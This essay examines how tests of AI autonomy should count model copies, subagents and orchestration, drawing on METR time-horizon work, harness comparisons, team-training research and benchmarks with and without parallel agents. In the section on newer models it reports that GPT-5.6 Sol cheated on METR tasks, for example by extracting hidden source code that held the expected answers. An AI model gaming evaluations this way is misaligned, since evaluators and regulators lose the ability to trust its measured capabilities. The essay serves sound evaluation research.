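# Counting copies, subagents and orchestration when testing an AI model's autonomy

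## What an autonomy test measures and where extra copies come in

An autonomy test measures how much work an AI system can do without a person stepping in. The tester sets a task, such as finding the fault in a program, supplies the tools, and then leaves the system alone until it finishes, gives up or reaches a limit. Testers have usually run one copy of one model, but many products now use more than one. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed several commercial systems that start a number of copies for a single request. In autumn 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI relayed OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Because the same trained model can run as one copy or as thousands, a figure for its autonomy means little unless the tester states how many copies took part.

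### Why rules need such a test

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would keep it a tool. The law would let people build systems that are very capable, very general, or able to act by themselves, but would ban or heavily burden systems that combine all three. To apply such a law, someone would have to measure whether a given system acts by itself to the degree that matters.

Existing law needs one too. The EU AI Act places general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in a separate class, and the European Commission can put a model there by decision. The criteria for that decision include evaluations of a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. The Commission has advised that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents. But the criterion doesn't specify a number of copies. The Act also presumes that a model belongs in the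 class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but this doesn't help here because that total stays the same however many copies the owner later runs.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention, which seems to describe behaviour. But most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so they record how well an agent performs and little about how often it would ask its user for help. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what a system can do on one scale and what its owner allows it to do on another, and a company may well tightly restrict a capable system. The dispute over copies concerns capability, or what a system could do if people left it alone.

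### Models, instances and teams

A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can load the same weights on many machines, and each running copy is an instance. Every instance has its own context, the text it can currently read. Two instances of one model start with identical abilities but share no memory, so information that one finds reaches the other only if text passes between them.

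An instance on its own only takes in and puts out text or other data. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its actions and returns the results. Most writers use "AI agent" to mean a model in a scaffold that can keep acting towards a goal.

An agent team is a group of instances working on the same task, and people often call a large team a swarm. Some teams have a lead agent, an instance that splits the task, hands out the parts and assembles the results. A subagent is an instance that the lead agent or the scaffold starts to work on one of those parts.

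Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token budget is the maximum number a run may use. In a test, the budget needs to include the tokens used by subagents, since a lead agent could otherwise get around it by delegating. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, similarly counts a subagent's requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

### The time horizon

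The best-known measure of this kind of capability is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced and the research organisation METR keeps up to date. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, run an agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run unattended. METR (2026) put the uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. Since May 2026, it has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

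METR runs each task six times to estimate a success rate. The six instances do not form a team, because they work independently and nobody picks the best result. METR argues that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among many people or parallel AI calls. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR's scale therefore deliberately excludes the work where extra copies most obviously help. Much real work falls between these two kinds because it can be divided, though not cleanly.

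### Four ways copies enter a run

The simplest way to use extra copies is to give several instances the same task and keep one answer. Epoch AI described Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro as working this way. The gain depends on whether the instances fail on different tasks, and on whether there is a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The system described in *AOrchestra* (2026) solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, when it had one attempt at each, and 86.06% when a success in any of three attempts counted. If every task had carried the same independent 80% chance, three attempts would have raised the score to 99.2%. The failures evidently cluster on certain tasks, which the system fails nearly every time, so a second or third attempt at them barely helps. METR saw a similar pattern with GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near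 its time horizon and always failed another third. Counting a success in any attempt tends to hide the second condition, because the right answer is picked out using the benchmark's answer key, which a user with three different answers doesn't have.

With a lead agent, the copies do different work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts subagents, each of which searches in its own context and sends back what it found. In early versions, a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage led one subagent to research the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains, and the lead agent started 50 subagents for some simple queries. Anthropic's engineers then added rules to the prompt for how many agents to use, from one for a simple fact to more than ten for complex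 research. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), the lead agent itself produced more subagents as the tasks grew more complex, although that did not necessarily make the team better than a single agent. The number of copies may therefore vary from task to task within one test, unless the test fixes it.

It is harder to set limits on agents that message one another as peers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature in which a lead session starts "teammates", who take jobs from a shared list and write to each other directly. The feature is experimental and off by default. Once a user turns it on, Claude can form a team in an interactive session without being asked, which a tester would want to know before reporting a result as the work of a single agent. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine, provided a shared forum and code repository,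 and had swarms of various sizes spend 12 hours building a fantasy game for the web. In the baseline prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together but let them decide how to organize themselves.

Finally, a team may mix different models. Anthropic's 2025 research system paired Claude Opus 4 as lead agent with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. Such a team's score doesn't measure either model alone. In *AOrchestra*, Gemini 3 Flash as lead agent reached the 80% on GAIA with subagents running the same model, and 60.61% with subagents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a less powerful model. The methods can also be nested. A lead agent with subagents made each of the three attempts behind the 86.06% figure.

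### One application, three counts

Suppose a firm wants a web application that lets customers book appointments. A lead agent reads the request, decides how the parts should fit together, and starts five subagents from the same weights: one for the database, one for the server, one for the pages customers see, one for sign-in and one for the tests. The subagents work at the same time. When the lead agent joins the parts, it finds that the booking page needs a field the database lacks, sends that piece back to be fixed, and then delivers the application.

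One model did this work, running as six instances. The six instances, the scaffold and the tools form one assembled system, which is everything a deployer (whoever puts the model to use) combines into a working product. Depending on the rule, the relevant count would be one or six.

| Kind of rule | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on the trained model, as in the EU AI Act's class for systemic risk | Models | 1 |
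| A test of one agent working alone | A single instance, without the other five | 1 of 6 |
| A cap on the copies that may run together | Instances | 6 |
| Approval of a finished product | Assembled systems | 1 |
| A limit on resources | Tokens or money, over all instances | The sum for all 6 |

A small change can alter some of these counts but not others. If the firm runs the test-writing subagent on a cheaper model, there are two models but still six instances and one assembled system. If it has the whole application built three times and keeps the best version, 18 instances take part but the number of models stays the same.

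Rating a whole system instead of its individual subagents can change the result. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, describe a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate each of its subagents at level 3 of 5 for capability, but the composed system at level 4, because the lead agent breaks a broad goal into steps and chains the subagents together to reach it. A second ExxonMobil system also has a lead agent and specialised subagents, but it is rated at level 3 because its lead agent only passes each query to the right subagent. These ratings are the company's own judgments and are not based on a benchmark. Still, they suggest that the number of instances alone is a poor guide to capability, and that a rule aimed at capability would have to consider how the lead agent uses them.

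### Agents, spending and time

Adding copies also changes how many tokens a run uses and how long it takes. In an invented example, one instance building the booking application alone needs five hours and two million tokens. The team needs two hours: half an hour to plan, an hour for the longest of the five parts and half an hour to join them. It uses four million tokens, because every subagent has to read the plan and some of the shared code before it can begin. The team therefore has six times as many agents, uses twice as many tokens and finishes in 60% less time. If its application is also better, a tester cannot tell from this comparison whether the division of labour or the extra two million tokens made the difference.

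Published comparisons have the same difficulty. Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Epoch AI calculates from these figures that a multi-agent system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Research time on complex queries fell by up to 90%, though part of that reduction came from letting each subagent use several tools at once. OpenAI says the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, makes a similar trade, using four agents by default and more tokens to get stronger results in less time.

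The time limit can even change which team size looks best. According to Understanding AI, the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 shows 100 agents far ahead of 10 or 30 when every team had two hours, and the smaller teams catching up when they had longer. Speed normally grows more slowly than the number of agents, a loss that economists express with an exponent, λ. A test result that gives only the number of agents therefore omits what the run cost and when the tester stopped it, both of which are needed to interpret the result.

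There are four main views on what the test should count. The narrowest is to test one instance alone, in a suitable scaffold, because this comes closest to measuring the model itself. The second is to let the model recruit and direct its own helpers, and to treat delegation as one more ability to examine. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for work with subagents, takes this approach. The third is to test the strongest system that a deployer could assemble from models, copies, scaffold and tools, because the outside world would have to deal with that system. The fourth is to stop counting copies altogether and regulate the resources a system uses, the effects it can have or the people who operate it.

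## The view that one instance should be tested alone

Under the narrowest of the four views, the instance being tested may not call on other instances. METR's usual practice comes close to this, as does the main leaderboard of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI. Both organisations, however, built their tests to track progress, not to enforce a law.

### The case for it

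A team's result depends on the people who design the team as well as on the model. They decide how many instances run and how the work is assigned and checked, and a good arrangement can raise a mediocre model's score. ARC Prize keeps custom-built scaffolds off its official leaderboard for this reason. The Decoder reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence used to build a system around it. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A team structure that engineers have tuned to one kind of work may do just as badly on another.

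A score that belongs to the model can also be compared with the scores of earlier models. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and testing software in January, it remeasured 14 of its 33 models, and the new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error. It left out some of the oldest models, such as GPT-2, partly because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty matters for a law, which would need the horizon itself rather than the trend. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,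 calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Testing one instance alone also costs less. A time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks, according to METR, and using a team of ten instances in every run could multiply the token bill several times over. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, mentions agents that already cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on a single benchmark. A test is worth more if a regulator or a university can afford to repeat it than if only the developer can run it.

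For a law, the most important argument is probably that one is the only number of copies that needs no justification. If the test allows a team, the tester must pick a number, such as 5, 100 or 10,000, and a deployer can always start more instances than that. With a limit of one, the logs show whether a run kept to the limit, and the developer knows before release what the tester will do.

### METR's comparison of four scaffolds

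A plain scaffold might make a model look weaker than it is. Programmers run Claude in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, and Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into these tools. In February 2026 METR published an experiment that compared four scaffolds to find out whether its own simpler ones were holding the models back.

ReAct is a simple loop in which one model instance does everything. The model takes an action, such as running a command, the scaffold returns the result, and the model reads it and takes the next action.

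Codex is a similar loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Its instructions are also much longer and include keeping a to-do list on long tasks.

In Claude Code, the main agent also works in a simple loop with elaborate instructions, but it can start subagents at any point to search the code or plan its next steps.

Triframe, a scaffold that METR developed, uses several subagents to choose each action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action, then repeats the cycle.

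METR already had time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and for GPT-5 in Triframe, so its researcher ran Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 again in Codex. In both scaffolds, Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. The researcher added messages telling the agent how many tokens remained, and made the software retry requests that timed out. Where Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, the researcher read the transcripts for technical faults, and gave credit for some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of a stray space or line break. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and the researcher checked the runs it flagged.

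| Model | METR's scaffold | Developer's scaffold | Scaffold that can use several instances | Bootstrap samples in which the developer's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

A different set of tasks would have given somewhat different horizons, so a small lead may be luck. To see how much luck could matter, the analyst draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates both horizons. The bootstrap share in the last column is the fraction of many such draws in which one scaffold came out ahead. A share of 50.7% means the two were about even. Codex's 14.5% leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

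The share indicates how confident we can be about which scaffold is better, but not how much better it is. Given the factor-of-two uncertainty in METR's horizons, the experiment would probably have detected a very large advantage for Claude Code but could easily have missed a modest one.

METR's researcher listed several limitations. Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, and its score was still rising somewhat when the budget ran out, but a rerun with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, barely changed the preliminary horizon. GPT-5-Codex might suit the Codex scaffold better than GPT-5 does, though the researcher doubted it would more than double the horizon. The software connecting Claude Code and Codex to METR's tests was rough, and a prompt telling agents not to give up early might have helped moderately.

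People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, checking the work as it goes, while METR's agents get no human input. This difference showed in the transcripts, where GPT-5 in Codex often finished by reporting to a user and offering to save its changes, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it had a limited number of queries, used most of them through an automated script, and forgot to print the results.

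METR concluded that the choice of scaffold made no huge difference for these two models and probably wouldn't for other recent ones. This supports testing a single instance in a plain loop, but METR doesn't report how often Opus 4.5 started subagents. If it seldom did, the tie with ReAct is weak evidence about their effect. METR's tasks also leave out easily divided work.

### Several instances inside one agent

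Triframe makes it harder to say what counts as a single agent. METR reports the result as GPT-5's time horizon, but several instances of GPT-5 took part in choosing every action, which makes them an agent team. For example, a step that used one advisor, three actors and three raters would involve seven instances.

The experiment therefore doesn't consistently compare one instance with several. The tool that could use subagents was the developer's for Opus 4.5 and METR's for GPT-5. METR also mentions preliminary measurements in which GPT-5 did better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. Extra instances may have helped one model and not the other, though METR doesn't say how large these differences were.

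A supporter of single-instance testing could reply that Triframe's subagents only help choose the next step. They don't divide the task among themselves, and only one action happens at a time, so the arrangement resembles a single agent thinking harder. I find this distinction reasonable, but it replaces a limit of one instance, which would exclude Triframe, with a limit of one action at a time. The new limit would allow Triframe with any number of advisors and raters, but would exclude a team whose members edit different files at once. Whoever writes the test has to say which limit applies.

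### How far a scaffold can move a score without copies

A scaffold can also change a score greatly without adding any copies. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long.

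The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. At "max", Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The adapter runs also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

ARC Prize describes no copies or subagents in either harness. It says its testing policy is to leave extra tools off by default and declare any that it turns on. Outsiders can't see everything that happens on OpenAI's servers, but ARC Prize's description suggests that memory is the cause.

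An earlier test by OpenAI supports this. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after each move in a game. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

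If a team in an elaborate scaffold beats a single agent in a plain one, the gain may come from how the scaffold stores and passes on what the instances have learned. A single agent with the same memory might do just as well. *Continual Harness* (Karten) describes a harness for the same games in which an orchestrator can both edit stored memories and run subagents. To attribute a gain to the subagents, a tester would need to turn them off and leave the memory on.

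People can also easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* described how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still large, but much of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

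Researchers have seldom kept the scaffold constant. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) examined earlier tests on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models on their list in the same scaffold. They then ran nine models themselves, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, and recorded the cost of each attempt.

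They found that the best scaffold depends on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark for using websites, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Testing every model in the same one of these scaffolds would therefore have favoured one company. The scaffold can also affect the cost of testing. In their most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, for scores two percentage points apart, but the model differed as well as the scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap in cost came from the scaffold.

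General-purpose scaffolds usually did worse than specialised ones. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, a specialised scaffold beat the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and on a set of software repairs one did so in 11 of 12. Kapoor and colleagues also had to discard results from one official customer-service scaffold because it contained examples from the test.

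So a rule to test one instance still leaves most of the score undecided unless it also specifies the scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by running trials on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. This gives every model a fair chance, but two points on METR's chart may come from different scaffolds. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses. The higher score seems more relevant to a legal threshold, since OpenAI's customers can switch on the same memory features.

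### Whether newer models change the result

Critics can object that METR's experiment is already out of date. Both models date from 2025, when Epoch AI predicted that developers would train later models to work together. A model with that training might gain far more from subagents than Opus 4.5 did.

METR's later work doesn't settle this, though it evidently shows that testing one instance alone doesn't guarantee a usable measurement. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct scaffold, although OpenAI had supplied a guide to setting up Codex, and its summary doesn't mention subagents. The measurement failed because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more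 than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, and adds that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's public description of its method has no rule for or against subagents. It lists Claude Code among the scaffolds METR may choose, so a model could have subagents in an official measurement if Claude Code suited it best.

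In one later comparison within a single model, R&D World reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in its multi-agent "ultra" mode. Forkast identifies the benchmark as Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and notes that nobody had independently verified the higher figure. Sol's failures fell by more than a quarter, from 11.2 to 8.1 in every hundred, but ultra mode's extra tokens may account for some of that. If the figures are right, subagents and extra tokens together gave a newer model a modest improvement on this kind of task.

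The tasks are also changing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks were becoming harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A project that takes several weeks is more likely than a two-hour repair to have parts that different instances could do at the same time, so February's tie between ReAct and Claude Code may not hold on such work, even for the models METR tested then.

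## The view that a model's own ability to delegate should be tested

Limiting a model to one instance prevents it from delegating, which a newer model may have learned to do. Suppose two models do equally well on the booking application when each works alone, and then both get a tool for starting copies of themselves. The first model splits the work sensibly, tells each copy what it needs to know and checks the results. The second starts too many copies, which repeat each other's work. Both models would get the same score on a single-instance test, although only the first could run a larger project without a person to organise it.

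On this view, managing helpers is as much a part of working without human help as planning or using a command line. If the model can manage helpers, the user no longer has to, so a test that prevents it from delegating understates how much autonomy the user will get. Supporters want the tester to give the model a simple way to start and message copies of itself, but not to build the best possible team for it. They count whatever the model achieves this way as its own work.

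### Designed structures and native delegation

In a designed structure, people decide in advance how the team will work. Anthropic's 2025 research system largely worked this way, and Epoch AI noted that the system's prompts fixed roles such as a "search subagent" and a "citations subagent". With native delegation, the model makes these choices itself, because its training has taught it when to start other instances, what to tell them and what to do when their results conflict. People who would test one instance alone object mainly that a designed team's score partly reflects the engineers' work. This objection largely doesn't apply to native delegation, because the skill is in the model's weights.

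In August 2025 Epoch AI forecast that designed roles would fade, as the prompt "let's think step by step" did once developers trained models to reason without being told to. It argued that the agent doing a task knows more about how to divide it than an engineer who wrote the prompt months earlier. It also cautioned that customers may not want to pay for the extra tokens, and that large gains need tasks that split into parts without much shared context.

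OpenAI has since moved in this direction, according to interviews with its researcher Noam Brown that Understanding AI summarised. In June 2025 Brown compared AI systems to cavemen because each worked in isolation, and complained that most research on teams relied on too much hand-holding. He has since said that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with messaging tools and shared goals. Brown called this very difficult, partly because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He mostly credited the later success to more general and powerful models and said little about the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to the ability.

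### How s³ trains a team

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published a method in much more detail in *s3*. They used reinforcement learning to train teams of four copies of a small open model, with no leader, assigned roles or fixed order of turns. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

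Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can't see its teammates' reasoning. It has one tool for sending a message to one teammate or all of them, and another for reading their messages. When a message arrives, the agent sees who sent it but not the contents, and can open it at once, later or never. Reading uses tokens and takes up context, so the model has to learn when a message is worth opening as well as when one is worth sending.

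The whole team receives one reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × U)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. U is the fraction of the team's combined token allowance that the agents used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875, one that succeeds with all of it earns 0.75, and a team that fails earns nothing. Needless messages therefore lower the reward slightly, but a team that succeeds always earns more than one that fails.

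Eight teams attempt each problem separately. The training software subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each team's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the successful teams get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, ignoring the small token penalty. The software applies a team's number to every token its members wrote. An agent that never found the answer, but sent the message that led a teammate to it, gets the same credit as the teammate.

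Jha and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and at least one agent has to submit all four numbers in ascending order. No agent can do this alone. In the second, every agent starts at the same point in its own copy of a maze with 391 rooms, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent reaches the exit. An agent can do this without help, but four agents with similar habits may search the same corridors.

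For the maze, the researchers also trained a solo version of the model. It trained on the same problems, with the same number of individual attempts and the same token allowance per agent, but each agent was rewarded only for its own success. At test time, four copies of it searched independently, and the group passed if any of them found the exit. Because both versions used four agents, the comparison tests whether learning to cooperate adds anything.

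### What cooperative training changed

| Training | Number task, four agents | Maze, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | – |
| Shared reward, without messages | – | 70.3% |
| Solo training, copies search independently | – | 80.2% |

On the number task, the untrained model succeeded 1.6% of the time with the same messaging tools. After training with the shared reward, it succeeded 93.2% of the time, and most teams had settled on having each agent send its number to everyone once. With individual rewards, many agents learned to stay silent. Late in that training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, although silence made the team less likely to succeed.

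The maze results are weaker. With four agents, cooperative training beat solo-trained copies by 9.4 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for two comparisons. With six agents, the gap was 7.3 points and was significant after the same correction. With eight or more, it nearly disappeared because independent search almost always succeeded too. The shared reward made no detectable difference here. An agent looking for the exit benefits from its teammates' reports whether or not it shares their reward.

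The team-trained model scored 19 points lower without messages, but this overstates what communication adds, because part of the drop comes from habits that only work well in a team. Without messages, the model did worse than the solo-trained copies, apparently because its agents tended to try the first door on the list, while the solo-trained ones spread out by chance.

In the maze, the team-trained model scored 8.3 points below the solo-trained one when run as a single agent, but 9.4 points above it with four agents. A regulator that tested one instance of each would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone planning to run a team. This is probably the best evidence that the narrow test can mislead, since both began as the same small model and had similar amounts of training.

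The result still comes from tiny models in an artificial maze. The larger of the two had 1.7 billion parameters (individual weights), and Jha and colleagues did only one training run per condition. People also supplied much of the agents' organisation. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on scripted examples in which agents announced which branch they were taking and reported dead ends, and it kept using those two kinds of message afterwards. When they skipped the examples, the four-agent team solved only 13.5% of the mazes, compared with 15.1% for solo-trained copies.

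Others have tried the idea on larger models. Jha and colleagues describe Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained a lead agent to send out parallel subagents but left the subagents themselves unchanged. They also describe Avalon-M1, a 120-billion-parameter model in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can fire them. A single agent given the same number of tokens and more time to think recovered about three fifths of Avalon-M1's gain. The other two fifths might come from the organisation, but Avalon's developers did not train a solo model on the same tasks, so some of that remainder could come from better general training.

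### Scores with and without parallel agents

Commercial models offer a rougher comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced the ultra mode in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave Sol's scores with and without ultra mode on Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp (web research questions) and SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws in complex software). The two Terminal-Bench scores match those R&D World reported, so those figures do come from the developer.

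| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | Share of Sol's failures that ultra removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.6% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp | 84.4% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 45.8% | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

On Terminal-Bench, switching on ultra raised the score about as much as moving from GPT-5.5 to its successor. On SEC-Bench Pro, a security benchmark, the successor added 25.4 points and ultra added only 3.1. Testing without ultra would have missed a real improvement on both benchmarks, but it would still have captured most of the progress on SEC-Bench Pro.

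None of these figures isolates the effect of delegation, because ultra also uses more tokens. OpenAI does not say how much of the division of labour Sol learned in training and how much the surrounding software supplies.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents. OpenAI's table of competing models also lists Mythos 5 at 88% but has no multi-agent entry for it, so the higher figure is best treated as unconfirmed. If it is correct, the gain is 5.3 points, nearly three times what ultra added for Sol on the same benchmark.

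Developers don't always distinguish between single-agent and multi-agent scores. In the text of its announcement, OpenAI credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with 92.2% on BrowseComp, but its table lists that score as the ultra result, which comes from multiple agents. For SEC-Bench Pro, the text uses the single-agent score. Readers could therefore mistake the two numbers for results from the same system.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel computation while it answers. OpenAI generally treated the ordinary model's safety results as a good guide to Pro's, but it evaluated Pro separately in certain cases where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards they called for. Pro's parallel computation need not involve delegation, since several attempts can run side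 by side without one directing another. But OpenAI's reasoning applies at least as strongly to a mode in which agents divide the work.

### Testing how well a model briefs its subagents

A team's success or failure doesn't show whether the lead agent led well. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tested one part of that job: deciding what each subagent needs to know. For the booking application, the subagent building the sign-in page would need the password rules but not the opening hours. If the lead agent left out the rules, the page would be broken, and if it sent everything to every subagent, it would fill their contexts with irrelevant information.

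PerspectiveGap has 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which might interest the model writing the instructions but is no use to the subagents. The model does each scenario twice, once by listing which pieces go to which role and once by writing the actual prompts. Comparing the two shows whether a model that can identify what each role needs also applies that knowledge when writing the prompts.

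No subagents run in the test. A fixed program checks the prompts for phrases distinctive to each piece of information. A response passes only if every role has everything it needs and nothing meant for another role. The researchers checked the program against 716 human judgments.

The average pass rate across 33 commercial models was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 led with 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model from the same family as Sol, with 42.7%, and Sol with 35.7%. The average response exposed about 2.2 pieces of information to a role that shouldn't have had them, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5.

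Sun and colleagues conclude that this skill is distinct from coding ability, chiefly because Claude Opus 4.8 did badly despite being a strong programmer. One model is thin evidence, but results from two OpenAI models support the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 beat Sol on PerspectiveGap, yet OpenAI reports a lower score for GPT-5.5 (59.4%) than for Sol (64.6%) on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. A tester therefore can't infer how well a model will brief its helpers from how well it codes.

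It is less certain that a low score means poor delegation. The researchers devised the rule that each role should get only what it needs, and a subagent given one irrelevant paragraph may still do its job perfectly. The scenario also sets the roles, so a model never has to decide whether to delegate or how many helpers to use. Sol scored low but still gained from ultra mode, which suggests that either a team can do well with imperfect briefings or ultra's software makes up for them.

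### Is a parallel mode part of the model?

Critics object that ultra is a product setting. OpenAI chose four agents, wrote the software that connects them and decided which customers may use it. It could change all of that without altering the model's weights. On this argument, ultra should be tested under laws that regulate products and left out of any tests the law requires for the model itself.

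The number of agents is part of the product, but the ability to use them may not be. The clearest evidence for this distinction comes from s³. On the number task, training changed only the weights, not the messaging tools or the instructions, yet the success rate rose by more than 90 percentage points.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reported a less controlled experiment, in which Y Combinator and Olam Labs had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play a strategy game against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. The GPT agents behaved more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader and voted on decisions. The GPT team won six of the seven games. This suggests that different models organise themselves differently in the same setting, although seven games can't show whether organisation or individual skill decided the result.

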